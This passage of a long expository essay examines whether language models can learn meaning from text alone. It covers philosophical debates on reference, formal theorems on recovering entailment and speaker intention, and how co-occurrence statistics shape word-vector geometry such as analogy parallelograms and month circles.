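- **History is enough.** Kripke himself held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. This shows that a new intention can break the chain. It is less clear that the chain also breaks when there is no intention at all.
- **The main cause is enough.** Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system can refer to whatever was the main source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source for that name, a system that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.
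- **Conceptual role is enough.** A model might mean *and* because it follows the rules for *and*: from A and B, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on has the same structure, so the rules give conjunction only if A and B already express something true or false.
- **A copy keeps its meaning.** A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's output can get its meaning from the training text in a similar way, because training makes the model sensitive to what people can understand.

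The rejoinder to the copying argument is the most relevant to text statistics. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the training text comes from people who speak English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If this text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same internal numbers and produce the same output. So the model can't be sensitive to the meanings, only to statistics that usually go with them.

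But a change of meaning would usually change the statistics. If *ice* meant fire and every other word kept its meaning, people would start to write that ice is hot. The text stays the same only if all the meanings change together, as in a permutation, or if the writers can't detect the difference, as with H₂O and XYZ. In a permutation, the relations among the words stay the same, so the example doesn't show whether the model has learned them.

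Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model might lack mental states that are about anything and still produce meaningful sentences, because language depends on a system that already exists. If he is right, the first premise is false, and a model's sentences can be meaningful for much the same reason that a photocopy is.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people can learn facts from strings that, on their view, mean nothing. They propose that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the strings. If someone asks a chat system whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, the reader takes *bat* to mean the animal, because only then is the answer relevant and informative. But the pretence wouldn't work so often if the strings were not already arranged much as a well-informed speaker would arrange them. That arrangement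 needs an explanation even if the output is meaningless.

### Text as a perceptual signal

Most of these replies accept that a language model doesn't perceive the world, and deny that this matters. Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, questions the contrast between reading and perceiving. Perception begins when an agent receives a signal, such as light, pressure waves or airborne chemicals, which it then processes. Yetman argues that text written by people carries enough information about the world to be a signal of this kind, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. He concludes that symbols can have grounding from text alone, but not that these models are perceivers.

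Comparing text to light is useful because both can carry information about an object without being the object. An eye receives light that has bounced off a dog, and the brain has to infer that a dog is there. But the light depends on the dog regardless of what anyone believes about it, while a sentence about the dog also depends on what the writer noticed, believed and thought worth mentioning. Someone can write a detailed description of a dog that never existed. Text could still be a signal, but a noisier one, and a learner would have to infer the writer's errors and omissions as well as the facts.

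### Reference without structure, and structure without reference

Luke can refer to Peano while believing nothing true about him except trivialities, such as that people call him Peano. Someone can refer to beeches without knowing anything that distinguishes them from elms. Cappelen and Dever's principle might even allow a bigram model to refer to Peano by printing his name, though the model would have learned only which words tend to follow which. So if a model's words refer because of their history, their referring is not evidence that the model has learned how their meanings are related.

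Coelho Mollo and Millière propose more demanding conditions, because a state has to carry information about the thing it represents. But a model could have a state that does this for one thing without having learned which sentences follow from which. They also suggest that a model's states may be about features of the world that don't match human concepts. A model with such states would represent the world without having learned the semantic structure of English.

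Suppose that, by coincidence, ants trace an encyclopedia in the sand, letter for letter. A model trained on a transcript of the trails would have the same internal numbers as one trained in the same way on the encyclopedia. If what a word refers to depends on its history, *beech* refers to beeches in the output of the model trained on the encyclopedia, but to nothing in the output of the model trained on the trails. But because the models have the same internal numbers, if either has learned that all beeches are trees and that not all trees are beeches, so has the other.

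## What has been proved about recovering meaning from text

How much a perfect learner could work out from text is partly a mathematical question. Researchers have proved theorems about whether text reveals which expressions mean the same, which sentences entail which others, and what a speaker intends by an utterance. The theorems differ in what information the learner has and what it must work out, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Under some assumptions about speakers, an ideal language model's probabilities reveal entailment. However, there are languages in which no learner can always recover sameness of meaning, and words alone often leave a speaker's intention uncertain.

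### Matching expressions with an oracle's help

Programmers' tests, like the `assertEquals` line in Michael's example, show which expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a learner could recover with unlimited information of this kind.

The learner can choose any two expressions and any surrounding code, and an oracle correctly reports whether the two have the same value there. Assertions in real code provide less information, because programmers test only what they care about and sometimes make mistakes. So if the learner fails with the oracle, the assertions in a corpus won't be enough either.

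The learner first gives each expression a representation. It can query the oracle any number of times, as long as it eventually stops. Then a judge without access to the oracle receives two representations and a context, and must decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The learner succeeds only if the judge is always right, for every language the learner might face.

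A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. In a language of sums, for example, 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. Python isn't strongly transparent, because the value of `x` depends on what an earlier line assigned to it. English isn't either, because who a word like *she* refers to depends on the context.

Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can always succeed with strongly transparent languages. The proof is a procedure:

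1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, with shorter strings first.
2. Given an expression, go down the list and ask the oracle whether each string has the same value as the expression.
3. Stop at the first "yes", and use that string's position in the list as the representation.

In the language of sums, the searches for 2+2 and 3+1 both stop at 4. A search always ends because the list includes the expression itself. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value. That value doesn't depend on context, so the judge only has to compare the numbers.

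A similar procedure works for other relations, including entailment. The learner then needs a table of the oracle's answers about an expression and every string before it in the list, so the representation grows exponentially with the expression's length.

The numbers are only labels. The learner finds out that 2+2 and 3+1 belong together, but nothing in the procedure connects them with four apples or four of anything else. The theorem is about relations among expressions, and the permutation argument about reference still applies to it.

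### The hidden number

The same paper proves that recovery is impossible for some languages whose expressions depend on context. Its example is a family of tiny programming languages based on Python, each with its own number m, which may be infinite. Every program in a language defines a function `leq()` that checks whether some finite number n is less than m, and the program then prints either `leq()` or `True`. The learner can see n, which varies from program to program, but not m, which is the same throughout the language.

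Suppose that m is infinite, so `leq()` equals `True` in every program. The learner asks the oracle about various values of n, the largest being 1,000,000, and the answer is always yes. The learner must eventually stop asking and settle on its representations.

But the learner would have received the same answers if m were 1,000,001, so it would have formed the same representations. The two languages differ when n is 2,000,000. Because the judge has the same information in both cases, it must be wrong about one of them. The same argument applies wherever the learner stops.

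This result limits guarantees of perfect success over unlimited contexts. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 40 questions for a limit of a trillion. Such a learner would make errors only on numbers above a trillion, but the definition of success allows none. The paper suggests a more tolerant definition as future work.

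*Ungrounded Meaning*, a blog post from April 2021, raises a more basic objection to the paper's original proof. That proof relied on the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops running, which people can't solve in general either, so they would fail the same test. The objection also applies to the hidden number, because someone who knows Python perfectly still can't tell from finitely many answers whether m is infinite or just very large. Failing this test therefore doesn't distinguish a learner that has only text from a person.

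Another objection in the post is that these languages are too weak to describe themselves. In English, a reader who understood *no* and *limit* could learn from the single sentence "There is no upper limit" what no finite number of assertions could establish. This seems right, although it assumes that the reader has already learned those words.

Strong transparency is enough for recovering meaning from text but isn't always necessary. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) mention in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* that a learner could master some finite context-dependent languages by going through every case. However, the models they trained did worse on a context-dependent logic than on a transparent one.

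Disagreement among writers causes a different problem. Suppose the oracle answers yes if at least one writer thinks two sentences have the same truth value. If one writer thinks both are false, the oracle answers yes, whatever anyone else believes. Even infinitely many questions can't then reveal whether some other writer thinks the second sentence is true. Merrill and colleagues suggest that this kind of oracle may be a natural model of a large corpus, which combines text from people who disagree.

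However, a yes-or-no oracle discards information that a corpus contains. If a thousand writers accept a sentence and one rejects it, that split affects how often the sentence appears. *Ungrounded Meaning* criticizes the paper for not modeling co-occurrence at all, and the next theorem depends on co-occurrence.

### Two cats and a truthful speaker

In a 2022 paper, Merrill and colleagues replace the oracle with an ideal language model, which gives the exact probability of every text. Their theorem therefore uses co-occurrence statistics in the broad sense. They describe the probability of a text as an average over possible writers, and ask whether someone who has only these probabilities can tell which sentences entail which others.

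In this paper, the meaning of a sentence is the set of worlds in which it is true, where a world stands for everything a writer believes. So sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every world where x is true. The worlds are latent variables, which a model never observes.

The simplest case assumes an artificial writer who picks each sentence at random, with equal probability, from all those she believes. Ending the text is always one of the options.

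Suppose there are only two worlds, which are equally likely. John has one cat in the first and two in the second. The language has two sentences:

- x: "John has at least two cats."
- y: "John has at least one cat."

In the world with one cat, the writer can say y or stop, so each option has a probability of 1/2. In the world with two cats, she can say x, say y or stop, so each has a probability of 1/3. To get the probability that a text begins with a given pair of sentences, multiply the probabilities within each world and add the results:

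| Opening | One cat | Two cats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, then y | 0 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 | 1/18 |
| x, then x | 0 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 | 1/18 |
| y, then x | 0 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 | 1/18 |
| y, then y | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 | 13/72 |

The theorem for this kind of writer is:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

Here p(xy) and p(xx) are both 1/18, so x entails y. In the other direction, p(yx) is 1/18 but p(yy) is 13/72, so y doesn't entail x. Someone could reach both conclusions from the right-hand column of the table alone, without knowing what the sentences mean.

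The proof compares the two probabilities world by world. If x and y are both true in a world, then that world contributes the same amount to p(xx) as to p(xy). If x is true and y is false, the world contributes to p(xx) only. So the difference between them is:

p(xx) − p(xy) = Σ p(w) / n(w)², summed over worlds w where x is true and y is false

Here n(w) is the number of options the writer has in that world, including stopping. Every term is positive, so the difference is zero only if no such worlds exist, which is the definition of entailment. In the example, p(yy) exceeds p(yx) by 1/8, which is the contribution of the world with one cat.

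How common each belief is doesn't matter, as long as every belief has some chance of occurring. If only one writer in a thousand thought that John had one cat, the difference between p(yy) and p(yx) would shrink from 1/8 to 1/4000. An ideal model would still give the right answer, but a real model with small errors could easily get it wrong.

### Speakers who try to be informative

Real writers don't choose true sentences at random, and they rarely say the same thing twice. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a similar theorem for Gricean speakers, whom they name after Paul Grice. These speakers try to tell the listener something new without taking too long over it. After saying x, a Gricean speaker with beliefs w says y with a probability proportional to:

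exp(α × I(y | x; w) − c(y))

The term I(y | x; w) is the information that y adds, measured as the logarithm of the factor by which y raises the probability the listener gives to w. If the listener thought one cat and two cats equally likely, hearing "at least two" would double the probability of two cats. The cost c(y) might be the length of the sentence. The parameter α controls how much the speaker cares about being informative.

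For these speakers, the theorem is:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

The left side compares the chance that the speaker adds y after x with the chance that she stops there. The right side makes the same comparison after she has said y, when repeating it would certainly be redundant. If y is just as redundant after x as after itself, then x entails y. Dividing by the probability of stopping, and comparing y with a repetition of y, cancels out the effort of saying y.

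Entailment implies the equation. The converse is less certain because it relies on an unrealistic assumption about the listener.

Suppose John's cat is either black or white, and the writers and the listener consider the two equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that α is 1 and every option has zero cost. After "It is black or white", a writer who thinks the cat is black is twice as likely to add "It is black" as to stop, because adding it doubles the listener's probability that the cat is black. A writer who thinks the cat is white never adds it. Averaged over the two writers, adding "It is black" is as likely as stopping, so the left side of the equation is 1. The right side is also 1, because repeating a sentence gives the listener no more information than stopping. The equation therefore holds, even though "It is black or white" doesn't entail "It is black".

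The paper's definition excludes this case by requiring that a sentence give the listener no information in any world where it and the preceding text are both true. But then "It is black" could never give a listener any information when it was true. The two sides in this example also balance exactly only because α is 1. If α is 2, the left side becomes 2. Such failures may therefore be rare, but the theorem doesn't cover every speaker who is informative and brief in the ordinary sense.

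In the paper's own simulation, Merrill and colleagues used an ordinary listener, who rules out worlds that contradict what she has heard, and set α to 5. The artificial language had three worlds and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of worlds. They generated up to ten million texts and estimated probabilities in two ways, by counting whole texts and with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it. They calculated the difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the equation, which, by the theorem, is zero when one utterance entails the other. On average, the difference was much closer to zero for entailed pairs than for other pairs, and the trigram model separated the two groups better than counting did.

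Real speakers also repeat themselves, for example in case the listener misheard. A 2024 test by Merrill and colleagues found that real models' probabilities contain information about entailment, but the sign of the score was mostly reversed.

A more general theorem in the 2022 paper makes no assumption about how people choose their words. It shows that the probabilities of texts determine a relation such as entailment if and only if any two ways of assigning meanings to sentences that differ on that relation also give at least one text different probabilities. In other words, any difference in entailment has to change how likely people are to write some text.

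This condition seems very plausible for entailment, since people who thought "two cats" was compatible with "no cats" would write differently. The permutation argument makes the corresponding condition for reference much less plausible. The general theorem does not show how to find the relation or guarantee that a computer could calculate it.

### How much text counting would take

An ideal model has exact probabilities, but a researcher with a corpus has to estimate them. Rare sentences are the main difficulty, because a few chance occurrences can change their estimated frequency by a large factor. Merrill and colleagues calculated how many training sentences would be enough to guarantee a good estimate by counting for sentences of up to k words. With their assumptions, the formula comes to:

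n ≈ 1280 × 21ᵏ⁺¹

The number 21 comes from an estimate that English is about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely words, with one added for technical reasons. Each extra word in the sentences therefore multiplies the amount of text by 21.

Four-word sentences need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the number used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Ten-word sentences, which are shorter than most in this section, need about 10¹⁷, some ten million times as many.

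These estimates allow a 10% chance of failure and an error of up to 1 in the logarithmic score, or a factor of about 2.7. Reducing the allowed error to 0.1 would require a hundred times as much text. The formula gives an amount of text sufficient for a guarantee under its assumptions, but less might be enough in practice.

The estimates are a strong argument against inferring entailment from raw counts. They apply less to language models, which can generalise from similar sentences to ones absent from their training data. But good prediction doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities are accurate enough for this test, because the test uses p(yy), the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that an error in p(yy) has almost no effect on a model's average loss, and training does little to correct it. A model could correctly represent that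 two cats are at least one cat and still fail the test because its estimate of how often people repeat themselves is wrong.

### A limit on recovering intentions

Entailment is a fact about a language as a whole, but what a speaker means on a particular occasion often depends on facts that her words don't mention. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, use information theory to work out how often anyone could recover the intended meaning from the utterance alone.

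Let M be the meaning that the speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context, which they assume the speaker and listener share. As before, H stands for uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after someone has read the utterance is:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that would remain even if the reader knew the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is usually small, since people normally understand each other. The second term is the information about the meaning that the context provides and the utterance alone does not.

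Remaining uncertainty limits how often a guess can be right. Suppose there are K possible meanings and a reader guesses correctly with probability a. To tell a friend what the speaker meant, the reader could first say whether the guess was right, and then, if it was wrong, say which of the other K − 1 meanings was correct. The average number of bits this takes can't be less than the uncertainty, so:

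H(M | U) ≤ h(a) + (1 − a) × log₂(K − 1)

where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It applies however the reader processes the utterance, because processing can't add information about its meaning. So the same limit applies to the internal states of any language model that receives only the utterance, no matter how much text it trained on.

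For example, if there are ten possible meanings and the utterance leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, a can be at most about 0.66 under the inequality, so even the best possible reader would be wrong at least a third of the time.

The best possible accuracy can be much lower than the ceiling of 0.66. It reaches 0.66 if one meaning has a probability of 0.66 and the other nine share the rest equally. But if the utterance leaves four equally likely meanings and rules out the other six, the uncertainty is also 2 bits, and the best possible accuracy is only 0.25.

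The theorem shows that an utterance may not contain enough information to identify what the speaker meant. A person who had only the utterance would face the same limit, however much of the world she had seen. For example, someone reading a stranger's note that says "Put it back" may know what all three words mean but not what to put back. The paper's title is therefore somewhat misleading, because the theorem doesn't show that a learner with only text fails to learn the language.

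Cheng and Cotterell argue that a system can't learn what it can't represent. This is true of the intention behind an isolated utterance, but it doesn't necessarily hold for regularities across many utterances, such as which sentences entail which, because a learner can combine evidence from all of them.

### Earlier text as context

Cheng and Cotterell's context includes everything except the current utterance, and so it includes the earlier conversation. In Durt's terms, it contains co-text as well as the situation. If T is the earlier text and S is the rest of the context, then the contribution of context has two parts:

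I(M; C | U) = I(M; T | U) + I(M; S | U, T)

A language model that reads the whole conversation has access to the first part. If that part supplies 1.5 of the missing 2 bits in the example with ten meanings, 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, and the ceiling rises from about 0.66 to about 0.94.

How much a long text helps therefore depends on what people wrote down. A novelist usually tells the reader who is in the room, what they want and what they have just said, while the two people moving furniture described none of this. The theorem lets us measure how self-contained a text is for a given reader by how little uncertainty about the intended meanings remains after reading it.

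### Dropped pronouns and colour names

Cheng and Cotterell tested their ceiling on artificial languages, Mandarin subtitles and descriptions of colours. The simpler artificial languages had ten meanings and ten contexts. Some symbols always had the same meaning, while the meaning of the others depended on the context, as the meaning of a letter in a simple cipher depends on the key. Someone who saw one of these context-dependent symbols alone could only guess among the ten meanings, but someone who also knew the context could identify the meaning with certainty. Small neural networks that saw only the symbols were more accurate when more symbols had fixed meanings, and they never exceeded the ceiling.

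The Mandarin test used the fact that speakers can leave out pronouns. Someone who has just had dinner with a friend can ask "Have chewing gum?", and the friend will understand the missing word as *you*. Cheng and Cotterell started from about 905,000 lines of television subtitles that contained exactly one pronoun, either spoken or dropped. Speakers had dropped it in 20.3% of the lines. The task was to identify the pronoun from the line alone, choosing from twelve possibilities.

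Researchers trained a small network to predict the pronoun from the internal states of six language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also been trained on images. A baseline that used the pronoun if it was there and guessed *I* if it wasn't had an accuracy of 0.85. The models did little better, and all stayed below the theoretical ceiling of about 0.93.

This result supports the theory less than it may seem to. The 0.93 ceiling appears to treat each line as one of only 13 forms (the twelve pronouns and no pronoun). But the models read the whole line, and the other words can give clues about who is involved. The ceiling for whole lines could therefore be higher, so a model could exceed 0.93 without contradicting the theorem.

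The models' small gain over the baseline is the more informative result. Either the other words in these short lines give little information about the missing pronoun, as Cheng and Cotterell suggest, or the small networks failed to extract what the models had represented. Cheng and Cotterell also note that larger models might do better. A next test could include the preceding lines of dialogue. If the line before was "I can still taste the garlic", a reader would have more reason to think that the speaker wants gum and is asking the other person for some.

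The colour test used a game in which two people see the same three coloured chips. One describes a target chip, for example as "darkish red", and the other tries to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 successful rounds and tried to recover the target's colour from the description alone. They represented each colour by three coordinates between 0 and 1, and counted a guess as correct if it was within a distance of 0.2 of the target. None of the models exceeded the calculated ceiling of 0.70.

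The figure of 0.70 depends on a second theorem, for continuous meanings, whose proof has a gap. The proof divides the space into cells around a set of marked points and assumes that a guess within the permitted distance always falls in the correct cell. But on a single scale with marked points at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a colour at 0.29 is in the first point's cell and a guess of 0.31 is in the second's, although they are only 0.02 apart. A guess can therefore be close enough to count as correct and still fall in the wrong cell, so the proof doesn't establish 0.70 as a ceiling.

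The point about colours doesn't depend on that proof. "Red" covers many shades, and the listener could identify the right chip because the other two were different. A transcript of the game doesn't include the chips, so it lacks the information that made "red" sufficient.

### Why the theorems are compatible

If an ideal model's probabilities reveal entailment, they also reveal whether two sentences have the same meaning, since two sentences are equivalent if each entails the other. This does not contradict the proof about the hidden number, because the two results make different assumptions. The entailment theorem assumes a finite set of sentences, each of which is true in the same worlds whatever comes before it. The proof about the hidden number uses unlimited contexts and an expression whose value changes between them. It also allows the learner only finitely many answers, whereas an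 ideal model has exact probabilities, which no finite corpus could supply.

Neither Cheng and Cotterell's theorem nor the 2021 theorem quite shows that the missing element is grounding outside language, although Cheng and Cotterell think both results point to that. The learner lacks a piece of information, such as the value of m or who is asking for gum. A sentence could supply it in some cases, but in others nobody has written it down.

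The two-cats example also shows that we can learn about entailment from an ideal model's probabilities without learning what a particular writer has in mind. Suppose the text begins "John has at least one cat." The probabilities show that this doesn't entail that John has at least two. But by Bayes' rule, the writer thinks John has one cat with probability 3/5 and two cats with probability 2/5, so even a perfect reader's best guess, one cat, will be right only 60% of the time.

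If the writer's next sentence is "John has at least two cats", the uncertainty disappears. If she stops, the probability that she was thinking of one cat rises to 9/13, or about 69%. A reader who then guesses one cat will be wrong about her belief in almost a third of such cases, even knowing everything about how the two sentences are related.

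## How co-occurrence counts produce semantic geometry

Much of the structure that researchers find in word vectors comes from co-occurrence statistics in the narrow sense, meaning counts of how often two words appear near each other. A language model learns from whole sequences, but these simpler counts are enough to place the months on a circle and to complete many analogies. Ordinary algebra turns the counts into vectors, so researchers can sometimes calculate in advance what shape the vectors for a group of words will have.

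### From counts to associations

Raw counts largely reflect how common each word is. In the small table of Wikipedia counts from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, *information* occurs near *data* 3,982 times and *cherry* occurs near *pie* only 442 times. But *information* and *data* are so frequent in that table that they would often meet by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by taking the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

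PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Suppose the sixteen cells of that table were the whole corpus. They contain 11,243 pairs, of which 477 involve *cherry* and 512 involve *pie*. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, we would expect 477 × 512 / 11,243, or about 21.7, pairs of *cherry* with *pie*. The actual count is 20.3 times as high, and the base-2 logarithm of 20.3 is about 4.3. The same calculation for three other pairs gives:

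| Pair | Count | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry, pie | 442 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 |
| strawberry, pie | 60 | 3.6 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| information, data | 3,982 | 3,696 | 1.08 | 0.1 |
| cherry, data | 8 | 241 | 0.03 | −4.9 |

*Cherry* and *strawberry* now have almost the same value for *pie*, although their counts differ by a factor of seven. But *strawberry* never occurs with *computer* in the table, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A common remedy, called positive PMI, replaces every negative value with zero.

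### Compressing the table

A full table has a column for every possible neighbour, so the next step is to compress it. Latent semantic analysis, which Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990, compresses a table with a row for each word and a column for each document. It uses singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns whose weighted sums come closest to the original table. A word's vector is its list of weights on those patterns.

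In the table of fruit and computing words, two patterns would account for nearly all the variation. Compression can also place words close together even if they never appear in the same document. If some articles use *car* and others use *automobile*, but both mention engines, roads and drivers, one pattern will fit both words.

Word2vec learns its vectors without building a table of co-occurrence counts. It gives each word one vector for when it is the central word and another for when it is a neighbour. When two words occur together, it adjusts their vectors to raise their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). For every such pair, it also draws k random pairs and lowers their dot products.

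Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that this procedure leads back to PMI. The program treats 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the dot product, as the probability that a pair is real and not random. With k = 1, it would meet *cherry* with *pie* 442 times as a real pair and about 21.7 times as a random one. The best probability is therefore 442/463.7, or 0.95, and the dot product that gives this probability is the logarithm of 442/21.7. That is the PMI of the two words, in natural logarithms. For any k, the best dot product is:

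x = PMI(w, c) − log k

Word2vec implicitly factorises a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, all shifted by the same amount. It fits two sets of vectors so that their dot products reproduce the table.

The derivation assumes that the vectors are long enough to reproduce every entry, but in practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg used vectors of at most 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 189,533 words. The program can then only approximate the entries, and it penalizes errors less for rare pairs than for frequent ones. Their proof doesn't determine which approximation the program reaches.

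### Which patterns the vectors keep

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered that question for a close approximation of word2vec that they could solve exactly. It has one vector per word, and its target is a matrix M with these entries:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

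The numerator measures how far a pair departs from chance, and the denominator keeps every entry between −2 and 2. For pairs close to chance, M is almost equal to PMI computed with natural logarithms. For *information* and *data*, both are 0.07. For *cherry* and *pie*, M is 1.8 and PMI is 3.0. If two words never occur together, M is −2, while PMI is minus infinity.

The solution depends on the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one for each word, for which multiplying by M scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues proved that, under a particular weighting of word pairs, word vectors with d coordinates encode the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinates are its entries in these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. During training, the vectors come to encode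 the eigenvectors roughly one at a time, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue.

On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the three strongest patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the words closest to the pattern had no obvious theme. The researchers also compared several ways of making vectors on a standard test of analogies:

| Method | Analogies correct |
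|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| the solvable approximation | 65.1% |
| direct factorisation of M | 66.3% |
| direct factorisation of positive PMI | 50.6% |
| direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

PMI performs so badly because its values become extreme for word pairs that rarely co-occur, and the compressed vectors then mostly describe those pairs. Factorising M nearly matches word2vec without using a neural network or reading sentences in order. The information that lets these vectors complete analogies must therefore be in the pair counts. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to next-token prediction models, where concepts also emerge as the main patterns in the training statistics.

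### Analogies as parallelograms

If you take the vector for *king*, subtract *man* and add *woman*, the nearest word is often *queen*. The four vectors roughly form a parallelogram. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives conditions on co-occurrence under which the parallelogram is exact, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves a related result with explicit error terms. These results leave open why ordinary text should come close to meeting such conditions.

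In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) suggest that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. The ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is then a product with one factor for each attribute. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is a sum with one term for each attribute.

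For example, suppose that two words occur together 1.8 times as often if they agree on royalty and 0.2 times as often if they don't. For gender, let the factors be 1.2 and 0.8. *King* and *queen* then occur together 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 times as often as chance would predict, while *king* and *woman* do so only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 times as often. The following vectors reproduce the PMI of every pair, apart from a constant that is the same for all pairs:

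| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| queen | 1.05 | −0.45 |
| man | −1.05 | 0.45 |
| woman | −1.05 | −0.45 |

*king* − *man* + *woman* equals (1.05, −0.45), the vector for *queen*. Subtracting *man* from *king* cancels what the two words share and leaves only royalty. The same calculation works with more attributes, as long as they act independently.

Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that analogies still work without the sentences that contain both members of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*. Korchinski and colleagues similarly found that cancelling the co-occurrences of such pairs in a table of Wikipedia counts barely reduced accuracy. Their model predicts this because *king* and *queen* also differ in how often they occur with *he*, *her*, *beard* and thousands of other words, so cancelling a single entry hardly changes the overall pattern.

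The model is a simplification and doesn't fit words with several senses, such as *bank*, well. The analogy test may also overstate how much word vectors capture about meaning, because many of its 19,544 questions are about grammar, such as *hand* is to *hands* as *rat* is to *rats*. Still, plural and past tense are attributes too, and the theory explains why they should have consistent directions.

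### Seasons and months on a circle

Many properties are a matter of degree. January is next to February, further from April and furthest from July. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) consider words that lie along a continuum like this. They assume that no position on it is special, so how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then have the same value of M as June and July.

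A case with four seasons shows what follows. Let M be 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.2 for adjacent seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| spring | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by the top row gives 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the other rows give 0, −1.6 and 0. The result is 1.6 times the original pattern, so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.6. The full set is:

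| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.8 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.6 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.6 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

To give each season a vector with two coordinates, we keep the two patterns with eigenvalue 1.6, scale each to length 1 and multiply it by √1.6. This puts winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only numbers for pairs of words.

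The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words, because each row of the matrix is the row above it moved along by one place. The eigenvectors of every such matrix are cosine and sine waves. If n words are evenly spaced around a cycle and θ is a word's angle on it, the word's coordinates are:

√(2/n) × [√λ₁ cos θ, √λ₁ sin θ, √λ₂ cos 2θ, √λ₂ sin 2θ, …]

Here λ₁ is the eigenvalue of the waves that complete one cycle a year, λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the waves that complete two, and so on. The two leading coordinates trace a circle if λ₁ is the largest.

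Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a circle. If we swap the values for adjacent and opposite seasons, so that adjacent seasons have −0.6 and opposite ones 0.2, the matrix has the same symmetry. But its largest eigenvalue is 2.4 and belongs to the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which puts winter and summer at one point and spring and autumn at another. A circle also requires that words close together in the year co-occur more than distant ones. In Wikipedia, M for two months falls roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows, and in that case slower waves always have larger eigenvalues.

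Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, except for *May*, which was out of place because it is also a verb. When they plotted a third coordinate, the circle bent into a saddle, as expected from the waves with two cycles a year. Historical years formed an open curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which an unusual number of articles discuss. For American states, the strongest patterns varied slowly across the map. This kind of slow variation also explains why a simple probe can read dates and places from word vectors.

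The proofs apply to word vectors, but the researchers found similar shapes inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When they gave the model only the names of the months, *May* was again out of place. With the words "The month of the year is" in front, *May* moved back towards the circle in the later layers, which can't happen with static vectors.

### The circle without the months' own counts

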